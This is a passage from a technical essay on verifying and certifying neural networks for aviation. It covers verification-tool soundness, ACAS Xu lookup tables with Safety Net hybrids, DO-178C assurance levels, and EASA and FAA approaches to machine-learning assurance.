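The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 problems and left out the easiest images, so the last figure understates how well the tools do on ordinary ones. The competition also includes VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only a single pixel. Another problem set uses vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters, which its designers made unusually small to keep verification feasible.

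Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. It classifies 83.5 percent of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0 percent stay correctly classified when each colour value changes by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

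### Rounding errors and wrong proofs

DO-333 accepts only sound methods, and rounding makes soundness hard to achieve. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), verifiers that researchers describe as sound are sound only for an idealised network with full precision, not for the one that developers install. A computer rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and both aircraft are at 5.12. It can calculate the sum of h3 in two ways:

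```
(5.12 + 5.12) - 10  =  10.2 - 10    =  0.2     (10.24 becomes 10.2)
5.12 + (5.12 - 10)  =  5.12 - 4.88  =  0.24
```

The correct answer is 0, so the network's error is 0.2 with the first order, just within the tolerance, and 0.24 with the second. If the verification tool uses the first order and the aircraft's computer uses the second, the tool can approve an input for which the aircraft gets a forbidden output. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so each rounding error is much smaller, but a large network performs millions of operations, and the errors can add up.

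Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and reset the calculation when the error grew too large. They acknowledge that this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in both 2025 and 2026, say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

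Rounding has made it difficult to decide which tool is right in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so both answers could count as correct when one tool proved a property and another refuted it. In 2026, a counterexample had to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers recalculated its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that other software could still give a different verdict in borderline cases.

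For a certified system, engineers could leave a margin for rounding error. They could prove that the altitude network's error is at most 0.19 in exact arithmetic and show separately that rounding on the aircraft's computer adds less than 0.01.

Tools can also be wrong because of programming errors. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN. They recorded none from the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant. But a clean record is limited evidence, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems, and a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Some problem sets therefore contain hidden counterexamples or have answers known in advance. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that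 others can check.

### Some properties or every output

Even a correct proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. That property may be wrong, and a solver can't tell whether a counterexample reveals a bad property or a faulty network. Property 2 of ACAS Xu failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

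A property can also be correct but too weak to rule out bad advice. Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, but they allow any of the four turns, including one that makes a collision more likely. Even if the network always gave the intended advice, someone would still have to show that aircraft following it avoid each other, which Katz and colleagues leave for future work.

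The regions must also cover the domain. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to only one of the 45 networks, so in most situations no property determines the advice. When a network takes only a few numbers as input, the solver can look for gaps by searching for an input that lies in none of the regions. If engineers had proved only that the altitude network is exact for sums of at most 10, this search would return an input such as (10, 10), and they would know that half the domain is still uncovered. To close every gap for ACAS Xu, they would need the right advice for every situation, which the original lookup table can supply.

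### The space between test images

For images, most proofs concern *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if changing each number in x by up to δ never changes its answer. Proof time grows quickly with δ. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1.

Local robustness guarantees a stable answer, but that answer may be wrong. For example, if both altitudes stay within 100 feet of (8, 4), the altitude network's output stays within 0.2 of 2, but the correct answer is about 4. Problem sets for image networks avoid this problem by starting from pictures with known labels, so each proof also shows that the answer is correct for every small change to the picture that the proof covers.

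But these proofs cover very little of the input space. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible levels each. A proof for changes of up to 8 levels covers at most 17 levels of each number, so it covers at most (17/256)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶¹⁸, of all possible pictures. Ten thousand such proofs would raise this to 10⁻³⁶¹⁴. Most of the remaining pictures are noise, but the proofs also leave out many realistic ones. If a camera moves slightly to one side, the pixels along the edge of a dark car can change by 100 levels or more, which puts the next picture far outside the proven region.

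*Global robustness* would extend test results to the inputs between test points. It requires that any two inputs in the domain that differ by at most δ give outputs that differ by at most a chosen amount. Without h3, for instance, a change of up to 50 feet in each altitude changes the altitude network's output and the correct answer by at most 0.1 each. If the network were exactly right at 10,000 evenly spaced test points, its error would then be at most 0.2 everywhere. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks, because the solver must handle two copies of the network at once and cover the whole domain. For pictures, an evenly spaced grid would also need far too many points.

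### Stating properties of images

A more useful property for a self-driving car would be that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. As with "in the same lane" in the earlier driving rule, nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, express the condition through the network's own internal features instead. Their method has four steps:

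1. People label pictures according to whether the road bends to the right. Engineers use these labels to train a small second network, the *characterizer*, which reads the neurons of a layer close to the output.
2. The engineers record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer over the training pictures, and sometimes also the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.
3. A solver looks for values within these ranges for which the characterizer detects a right bend and the rest of the network suggests steering far to the left. If there are none, the property holds as long as the values stay within the ranges.
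4. During driving, a monitor raises a warning if a value leaves its range.

The solver analyses only the last few layers, so the method can handle networks that would otherwise be too large. The ranges are necessary because without them the solver finds counterexamples that correspond to noise, which experts dismiss.

If all training flights for the altitude network were at or below 5,000 feet, h3 was always 0 during training. Engineers can prove that the network is exact if they assume that h3 stays at 0. The assumption fails for the input (8, 4), where h3 outputs 2, but the monitor would detect this and raise a warning.

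Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a network from Audi that suggests where a car should drive next, using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They proved that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead in a right bend, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the characterizer was hardly better than chance. The late layers had probably discarded this information because it was not needed to compute the output.

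The proofs also assume that the characterizer is never wrong. If it misses a right bend, the proof doesn't apply to that picture. Let γ be the probability that a picture shows a right bend and the characterizer misses it. The guarantee then holds only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network also behaves safely on every training picture that the characterizer missed. Engineers have to estimate γ from labelled pictures, so the guarantee is still subject to the limits of statistical testing.

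Another approach puts a second network in front of the first. In one VNN-COMP problem set, an image generator supplies the input to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A property can then refer directly to the aircraft's position, and a proof covers every image that the generator can produce for that position. The proof does not cover real camera images that the generator cannot produce.

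## When can every input be checked against a reference?

The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance imitate a lookup table that already lists the right advice. Engineers can therefore run a network on every situation in the table and compare the answers, without needing an image generator to specify what the network should do. This is the closest anyone has come to input-output traceability for a trained network.

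The table's designers calculated it in advance. For each listed *state* of an encounter (the distance, angles, speeds and time available), it gives the expected cost of each of the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest expected cost. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, count nearly 90 million states in each of five tables, one for each previous advisory. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, treat these tables as the requirement because they are part of the ACAS Xu standard. The set of permitted outputs, S(x), then contains exactly one advisory for every listed state.

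The difficulty is memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tables take up about 4 GB with all the costs included, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

### Storing the disagreements

A network takes up much less memory but makes mistakes. A hybrid design called a Safety Net corrects them:

1. Train a network to imitate the table.
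2. Compare the network with the table everywhere.
3. Store every state for which they disagree, together with the table's answer.
4. In flight, look for the current state among the stored entries first, and ask the network only if it isn't there.

Developers both train and test the network on the whole table. Testing on the training data is normally a serious mistake, but this table contains every state the network will have to handle, so memorising it is the goal.

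For the altitude network, engineers could calculate a reference table of |x1 − x2| in steps of 200 feet. Each altitude has 51 possible values, which gives 2,601 pairs. The network is exact for the 1,326 pairs that add up to at most 10, so the engineers store the reference answers for the other 1,275. For (8, 4), the system finds a stored entry and returns 4, although the network alone would return 2. The neuron h3 is still in the network and serves no requirement, but it no longer affects the answer for any listed pair.

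### Proofs for whole boxes

Damour and colleagues compared the network with the table over continuous regions. The values in the table divide the input space into boxes, with a listed state at each corner. They fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation at zero. That left three inputs (the distance and two angles) and 304,000 boxes.

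The goal for each box was to prove that the network can only give advisories that the table gives at one of the box's corners. DeepPoly, a fast abstraction tool, settled many boxes in about 15 minutes. Exact solvers, including Reluplex, then ran for 48 to 63 hours on the rest. Any box without a proof went into the Safety Net.

In 87 percent of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so a proof guarantees that the network gives that advisory everywhere in the box. The guarantee is weaker in the other boxes. If one corner has "weak left" and another has "clear of conflict", the network may give either advisory at any point in the box.

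The result is also limited because the team fixed the speeds at values that are the worst case "most of the time", but not always. Covering all the speeds in the table would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million, and the solvers would need eight to ten months at the same rate.

The two best designs agreed with the table on 95.4 and 95.8 percent of states. Christensen and colleagues report that their networks take up 122 and 218 MB and their stored boxes 162 and 39 kB. The network sizes look too high. A network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons has about 13,300 parameters, so 45 of them would need only 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter. Pagetti (2023), who co-wrote the study, later gave a total of 3 MB for 45 networks. Even at 2.4 MB, the networks would take up far more memory than the stored boxes.

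Average agreement can hide dangerous errors. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the older ACAS Xu networks, the ones analysed with Reluplex. The networks matched the table on 92 to 99 percent of the "clear of conflict" states, but on only 57 to 70 percent of the states that call for a turn. Part of the gap may come from changes to the table, since the networks learned from an early version. A Safety Net would correct all these errors, but the stored entries, not the network, would then often guide the aircraft in an emergency.

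### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) replaced the proofs with a simpler check. They ran each network on every point of a grid and stored the points where it was wrong. They used two open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Julian and Kochenderfer had built these as simplified examples in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), partly because some of the real systems are not public.

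| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

By these averages, the vertical networks are wrong on 2.23 percent of their states, or about 814,000, and the horizontal networks on 0.35 percent, or about 7,500. Yet the paper states that the vertical system stores a share of its inputs 10 to 100 times smaller than the horizontal system does.

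The second statement is about medians over many training runs, so the two statements could both be true. For example, if eight vertical networks were perfect and the ninth were wrong on 20 percent of its points, the median error would be zero and the average 2.2 percent. Christensen and colleagues don't reconcile the two statements. The averages are safer to use for the finished systems because they fit the reported memory of roughly 280 bytes per vertical entry and 210 per horizontal entry.

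Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need. This comparison favors the hybrids, because the real system covers far more situations. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Both hybrids also return only an advisory, without its cost. A plain array with one byte per grid point could do the same job in less memory than either hybrid, using 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB, but the array could also be packed more tightly.

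The hybrid could save more memory at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similar grid over the whole operating range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states per partition (the part of the input space that one network handles). If checking ran as fast as it did for HCAS on their workstation, one partition would take less than seven hours.

Storage is the harder problem. If there were again 40 partitions and the networks were again wrong on 0.35 percent of states, the system would have to store 168 million states. At 21 bytes each, for five coordinates and an advisory, they would take about 3.5 GB. That is much less than the 48 GB needed for the plain array, but the hybrid still would not fit into 512 MB. The networks might also make more errors on the more complicated table.

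A complete reference table makes a network easy to check, but it also makes the network less necessary, because engineers can compress the table in other ways. Boniol and colleagues use *binary decision diagrams*, which test the bits of the input one at a time and merge identical branches. They reduced one of the five tables, which has nearly 90 million states, to a diagram of 483,638 nodes. The diagrams leave out the costs but give the same advisory as the table for every state. Boniol and colleagues could also check that exactly one advisory applies to each state, so the diagrams have no gaps or contradictions.

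### Between the grid points

Aircraft rarely fly exactly at the listed distances and angles, so the system of Christensen and colleagues rounds each input to the nearest grid point before using the stored entries or the network. Jia and Rinard had proposed the same step for ACAS Xu in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021). Rounding reduces an infinite number of possible inputs to a finite list, so running the network on every input in the list shows every output it can produce in operation.

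But the correct answer for the grid point may be wrong for the actual input. In the altitude example, rounding to steps of 200 feet moves each altitude by at most 100 feet, so the difference between two altitudes changes by at most 200 feet. This equals the tolerance, so the combined system meets its requirement for every pair in the domain. With steps of 1,000 feet, all listed pairs would still be correct, but the pair (7.6, 4.4) would become (8, 4) and the system would return 4 instead of 3.2.

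An advisory has no tolerance of this kind. Suppose the table lists two distances, with these costs:

| Distance | Cost of a turn | Cost of "clear of conflict" | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 feet | 10 | 30 | turn |
| 7,000 feet | 10 | 0 | clear of conflict |

At 6,200 feet, a system that interpolates between the rows calculates a cost of 12 for "clear of conflict" and advises a turn. A system that rounds uses the row for 7,000 feet and advises "clear of conflict".

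Published descriptions differ on how the real system reads its tables. Boniol and colleagues describe a lookup at the nearest point, while Christensen and colleagues write that the original implementations interpolate and that their own rounding is a deliberate deviation. If the standard prescribes the nearest point, rounding is part of the requirement. If it prescribes interpolation, the hybrid can differ from its reference between grid points, and someone has to show that this is safe. According to Jia and Rinard, nearest-point lookup was accurate enough for ACAS in simulations, but these cover only a sample of inputs and do not prove it accurate for all of them.

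Rounding also removes a possible advantage of networks. Katz and colleagues report that a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies continuously between the listed states, but a Safety Net with rounding can be no better than the table.

### Where the burden of proof moves

*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) applies assurance-case patterns to ACAS Xu. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to its evidence. In Christensen and colleagues' summary, the ACAS Xu table is the specification, so exact agreement with it counts as exhaustive verification against the requirements. Christensen and colleagues argue that their own system meets several of EASA's objectives for machine learning in the same way.

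They add that the quality of the network affects only how much storage the Safety Net needs. Even if the network always answered "clear of conflict", the Safety Net would store every state that calls for a turn, and the combined system would still match the table. The argument establishes correct outputs at the grid points without justifying any part of the network, and it is only as strong as the table, the rounding and the software that connects them.

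A neural network that copies its reference table perfectly also copies the table's mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked a development version of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. They first proved the conditions under which a climb or descent advisory prevents a collision or leaves time for a later advisory to prevent it. They then compared the table's advice with these conditions in all 648 billion listed states, which took a cluster of ten computers about eight days.

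Jeannin and colleagues found between 31.6 million and 898.7 million states, at most 0.14 percent of the total, in which the table's advice failed the conditions although another advisory would have met them. The number depends on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. Not all of these states are dangerous, because the conditions are stricter than necessary, but the comparison did reveal unexpected behaviour in the table. Jeannin and colleagues call their check a test, not a verification, because they checked only the listed states, and ACAS X interpolates between them.

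A fault in the lookup code can send the system to the network in exactly the cases where the network is known to be wrong. Suppose the software for the altitude example rounds an altitude to three steps of 0.2 and calculates 3 × 0.2. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 0.6000000000000001, which does not equal a stored value of 0.6. For the pair (10, 0.6), the software would find no stored entry and run the network, which returns 8.8 instead of 9.4. Numbering the steps and storing whole numbers would prevent this particular error.

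Larger systems also need to select the right network and the right table of stored entries. DLR's *SafetyNet Manifest*, a file format for describing such systems, requires each allowed input to have at least one network or table that covers it, and at most one of each. The format's automatic checks can't enforce all of its rules, so developers need a separate validation program. The lookup code and the validator are ordinary software, so engineers can trace them to requirements and measure their code coverage with the usual methods.

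Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on a workstation. When two advisories have almost equal scores, a processor that rounds differently could produce the other one. Engineers can avoid this problem by repeating the whole comparison on the aircraft's computer, or on one that gives identical results. This check covers the installed program, whereas most formal proofs apply to an idealised network.

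Because nobody can trace the inside of the networks, Damour and colleagues checked agreement and also ran simulated encounters to compare how the hybrid and the original table behave over time.

### Which functions have a usable reference?

Every input can be checked if engineers can list all the inputs and have a reference that they obtained independently of the network. Control tables such as those of ACAS Xu meet both conditions. Networks that replace an existing calculation, such as an estimate of an aircraft's braking distance, can also meet them, because engineers can run the original program at each point on the input grid.

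The network must have few input variables. With 40 steps per variable, five variables give about 100 million states and six give about 4 billion, which a computer can check. Ten variables give about 10¹⁶ states, which would take about 6,600 years to check at 20 microseconds per state. The steps must also be fine enough that rounding does no harm, which further increases the number of states.

A network that detects other aircraft in camera images meets neither condition, since nobody can list all the images or the correct answers for them. Engineers could label a large sample and store every image that the network gets wrong, but new images would hardly ever match a stored one because a camera almost never takes exactly the same image twice.

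Rounding to the nearest stored picture would not solve this. A distant aircraft may fill only a few pixels, so a picture that contains one can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a picture of the same sky without an aircraft than to any other picture of an aircraft. The nearest stored picture could then have the wrong answer attached.

This limitation also affects a collision avoidance system that gets its distances from a camera. If another aircraft is 5,000 feet away and the camera system reports 20,000, a Safety Net will return exactly the advice that the table gives for 20,000 feet.

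## What do certifiers accept in place of full traceability?

Most of the networks that companies want to put on aircraft have no reference table to check against. As of September 2026, EASA had proposed rules for machine learning but not adopted them, and the last published reports on the industry's standard still described it as a draft. Meanwhile, developers can use the existing standards where a failure would do little harm, or agree with the authority on substitute evidence for a single project.

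### The airport sign reader at level D

Dmitriev and colleagues checked each DO-178C objective and concluded that a neural network can meet all those that apply at level D, the level of a system that only reads airport signs aloud to the pilot.

The developers train the network as part of the system design and give it to the programmers as a design model, in place of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything. The one remaining coverage objective is that tests cover every high-level requirement. The developers can show this by comparing the lists of tests and requirements, as they would for any other program.

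The argument depends on how the developers classify the weights. If they classified the weights as a parameter data file, DO-178C would require them to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, even at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network, so they put the weights into a design model, where this objective does not apply.

Authorities don't look inside conventional software at level D either. Nobody has to trace the source code or record which lines the tests ran, so the line of code that silences the gear alarm after thirty seconds could pass. Authorities accept this risk because a failure at level D has only minor effects.

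### Level C with two networks

A sign reader that can brake the aircraft needs level C, where tests must cover every low-level requirement and every statement in the code. One image is usually enough to cover every statement. But nobody can review a list of weights for accuracy and consistency, or say which tests cover the "requirements" that the weights express. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers cannot meet the review and requirement coverage objectives for a network.

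*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a later case study by the same group, argues for level C by using two dissimilar networks. ARP4754A, the guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, lets developers build two independent components one level lower than the function they perform, provided that the hazard can occur only if both go wrong. Two networks at level D can therefore support a function at level C. Adding the second network removes the objectives that neither could meet, but it doesn't make the first any easier to trace.

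The same rule explains why the argument goes no further:

| Level of the function | Level of each component | Can a network reach it under DO-178C? |
|---|---|---|
| C | D | yes |
| B | C | no, because tests must cover low-level requirements |
| A | B | no, for the same reason |

The two networks also have to fail independently, which is hard to show. Suppose each misreads half of the signs in the most difficult 1 percent of images, such as those taken in fog at night, and 0.5 percent of the rest. Each then has an error rate of about 1 percent. If the errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about one image in 10,000. But because the same images are difficult for both, they are both wrong on about one in 400. Different architectures and separately collected data can reduce this overlap, but two networks trained only on clear days would probably both perform poorly in fog.

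Comparing the two outputs can also discard correct answers. In this example, one network is right and the other wrong on about 1.5 percent of images, and the system gives no answer for those images if it withholds its answer whenever the networks disagree.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA's *Concept Paper* sets out what the agency expects to ask for when developers cannot follow the ordinary traceability chain. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA can apply the paper to an individual project through a document called a certification review item, though the paper is not a binding rule.

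Its central idea is *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to give confidence that a trained model does what its developers intended and will keep doing it on new inputs. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. They refine requirements on the way down and test against them on the way up. EASA adds a second V, because developers have to verify a network once after training and again after they convert it for the aircraft's computer. The steps are roughly as follows:

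1. Write the requirements for the component that contains the network, define its operational design domain, and state how good the data must be.
2. Collect, label and prepare the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the design and the training settings, train the network, and compare versions on the validation set.
4. Verify the trained network on the test set.
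5. Convert the network into software or hardware for the aircraft.
6. Verify the installed version.
7. Confirm that the earlier checks were complete, and verify the component's requirements in the finished system.

Ordinary development assurance still applies to the software that runs the network and to everything around it. Graphics processors still need new guidance, because the existing hardware rules don't cover how these processors share memory and schedule their work. EASA excludes networks that keep learning in operation.

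Developers can repeat steps, but EASA warns that correcting the data or settings after a disappointing test may invalidate the test set. They may then have to collect a new one.

### What developers have to trace

The process includes plenty of other traceability. Developers trace each parameter of the network's operational design domain to a corresponding condition in which the whole system will operate, if there is one. Image blur from a vibrating camera, for instance, has no corresponding condition because a description of the aircraft's mission would not normally mention it, although it affects the network.

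Developers also have to trace every dataset, including intermediate versions, back to its source and show that someone else could reproduce each operation on the data. They put the datasets and the tools that transformed them under version control. This covers much of what Aravantinos and Diehl proposed, though developers don't have to link individual images to requirements.

The choices that shape training are less closely connected to the requirements. Developers record the model family, loss function, initial weights and expected performance as requirements of their own. EASA concedes that many of these may not trace to higher-level requirements and treats them as derived requirements, which developers must validate and pass on for the safety assessment.

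In ordinary software, a derived requirement usually concerns a detail, such as the format of a message, whereas the loss function influences every answer a network gives. A safety assessor can check that the developers chose the loss function sensibly, but can't use it to predict what the network will do with a particular image.

When developers use a model bought from another company, EASA wants them to identify and deactivate any functions they don't need. Engineers can deactivate part of an ordinary program with a switch in the code, but in a neural network the unneeded function may share neurons with one they want to keep. EASA's objective doesn't include a method for separating them.

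### Limits on the error rate

Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the network may perform in operation than in development. As an example, EASA gives a bound based on the *VC dimension* d, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that the models in the family can sort into two classes in every conceivable way. With n training examples and a probability δ that the bound fails, the formula is:

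`gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)`

With δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap for a simple family with VC dimension d = 100 is 23 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 3 points for a million. For a family with d = 10,000 and 60,000 training examples, the limit is 64 points, and the VC dimension of a large network can be far higher than 10,000.

EASA acknowledges that generalization bounds for large networks are often useless without an unreasonable amount of training data. Until better bounds exist, developers can calculate one from a large separate test set. In practice, this makes LM-04 a statistical test with the usual limits of such tests.

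EASA is more cautious about unsupervised learning, in which the training examples have no labels. It would at first accept components trained this way only at level D or its equivalent in air traffic management, partly because bounds are harder to obtain for them.

### Tests of the requirements and the domain

Requirements-based testing remains almost unchanged. Under objective LM-10, developers test the trained network against its requirements and confirm that the test cases cover all of them. Under IMP-11, they repeat this after the network is installed, first on the aircraft's computer and then with the real sensors and other parts of the system, or with representative interfaces to them.

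DO-178C uses structural coverage to check whether the tests were thorough enough, but objective LM-16 uses coverage of the operational design domain instead. The tests should cover all pairs of the domain's parameters, and the stability checks should extend over the whole domain. The list contains no measure of coverage inside the network, which is understandable because the studies of neuron coverage found so little.

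LM-16 doesn't set how finely to divide each parameter, and for the altitude network that choice can decide whether pairwise tests expose the fault.

Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss a failure that requires three. For example, a network might misread a sign only when it is raining, it is night, and the sign is tilted, and the tests might never combine all three. EASA allows stricter checks of the data. For instance, developers can divide the domain into boxes along all its parameters at once and count the examples in each box.

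### Stability and robustness

Developers have to check that both the training and the finished network are stable. They first replace some of the training data or change the random starting values, and check whether the algorithm still produces a similar network. A stable network also gives similar answers to similar inputs, so they then disturb the finished network's inputs throughout its domain, for instance with the noise expected from a sensor.

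The faulty altitude network is exactly as stable as one without the fault, even where its output is wrong by 10,000 feet. Across the whole domain, changing each altitude by up to 50 feet changes both the network's output and the correct answer by at most 100 feet.

*Robustness* means coping with adverse conditions. EASA wants tests that cover snow, fog and inputs from outside the domain, as well as adversarial test cases, which it describes as cases that are "not based on the requirements" but may affect the expected behaviour. DO-178C requires every added test to come from a requirement. EASA's departure from this rule is sensible because a search that starts from the network itself can find failures that nobody thought of when writing the requirements.

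EASA calls formal methods promising for this purpose but considers them limited to local evaluations, meaning small regions around single inputs. It relies on them more heavily for the narrower task of checking a network after developers round its weights or convert it to another format. Developers have to show that the network's important properties have not worsened, and EASA expects this to require specific methods such as formal verification.

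### Explanations for engineers

Explainability is the only part of EASA's framework that deals with the network's internal workings. EASA separates the explanations that a pilot needs during a flight from those that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. Explanations for the latter group should at least help with "strengthening the input-output link", finding leftover bias, and showing that there are no unintended behaviours.

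These aims come close to input-output traceability, but the available methods are much weaker. For image networks, EASA lists pictures of what individual filters react to, inputs that most strongly activate a neuron, and heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an output. It calls the list illustrative and expects research to produce better techniques. It also acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough.

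A developer could meet the objective as written by identifying who needs explanations, choosing some methods and documenting them. For the altitude network, an engineer who looked for the inputs that activate h3 most strongly would find (10, 10), and running the network on that input would reveal the worst error in the domain. For a camera network, the same method might produce a strange texture that nobody can connect to a requirement. The objectives set no limit on how much of the network may remain unexplained.

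### What is still in draft

EASA (2026) opened a consultation on Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

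mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that EASA calls the description of the operational domain a "proxy" for traceability. If nobody can trace an output to a rule, the developers can at least show that the input was of a kind they had declared the system able to handle. The blog also describes two new proposals. Developers could gather evidence by letting a system run alongside normal operations without controlling anything. And if a system clearly makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

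A network can fail on inputs inside its declared domain. The altitude network, for example, gets the pair (8, 4) wrong, even though the pair lies well inside its domain. The declaration is therefore a useful proxy for traceability only together with evidence that the network works throughout the domain.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal is meant to apply those standards to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said it was planned for 2026.

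Industry is writing a more detailed standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, two organisations that publish aviation standards, has worked on such guidance since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA about the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development. A EUROCAE work list sets June 2027 as the target for a report with supporting information.

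The seventh draft applies only to networks that engineers train on labelled data before installation, and only where the safety assessment requires level C or lower. According to the presentation, the low-level design comes from a machine and does not trace directly to functional needs. The committee responds by limiting unintended behaviour at the level of the whole system and judging the network by its measured performance.

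The presentation states that a deployed model is software and is therefore either correct or incorrect. It also describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These views are compatible only if "correct" means that the network stays within its permitted error rate. A network could then be correct as a component and still give a wrong answer on a particular input, even though no requirement permits an error on that input.

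The car industry has had a comparable document, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its abilities fall short. ISO/PAS 8800 too guides developers through safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in operation, and they combine the results in an assurance argument. As in EASA's approach, the argument relies on many kinds of evidence and doesn't require an explanation for every weight.

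### The FAA and the overarching properties

The FAA has moved more slowly towards detailed objectives. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from those that keep learning in operation. It calls for introducing AI incrementally, starting with lower-risk uses. When a new technology has no accepted standard, the FAA and the developer can use an issue paper to record what evidence the project needs. The project can then go ahead without a standard, but the FAA doesn't usually publish issue papers, so outsiders can't easily find out what evidence it accepted.

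*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current methods for verifying such systems. It finds that it is uncertain how to certify them with confidence, and that safety-critical uses will require significant advances in both assurance frameworks and certification. It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on runtime monitoring.

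Another proposal would replace the long list of objectives with three *overarching properties*. Michael Holloway of NASA explains them in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019):

- *Intent*: the stated behaviour is a correct and complete account of what people want the system to do.
- *Correctness*: the system behaves as stated under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the system that the stated behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

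Innocuity deals with unintended function directly, and it is more lenient than traceability. With a bias of −19.9, the altitude network's h3 would still fail a strict trace, but it would change no answer in the domain by more than 0.1. The developers could therefore argue that it is harmless and leave it in. They would also have to consider foreseeable faults, such as a broken altimeter that turns h3 on.

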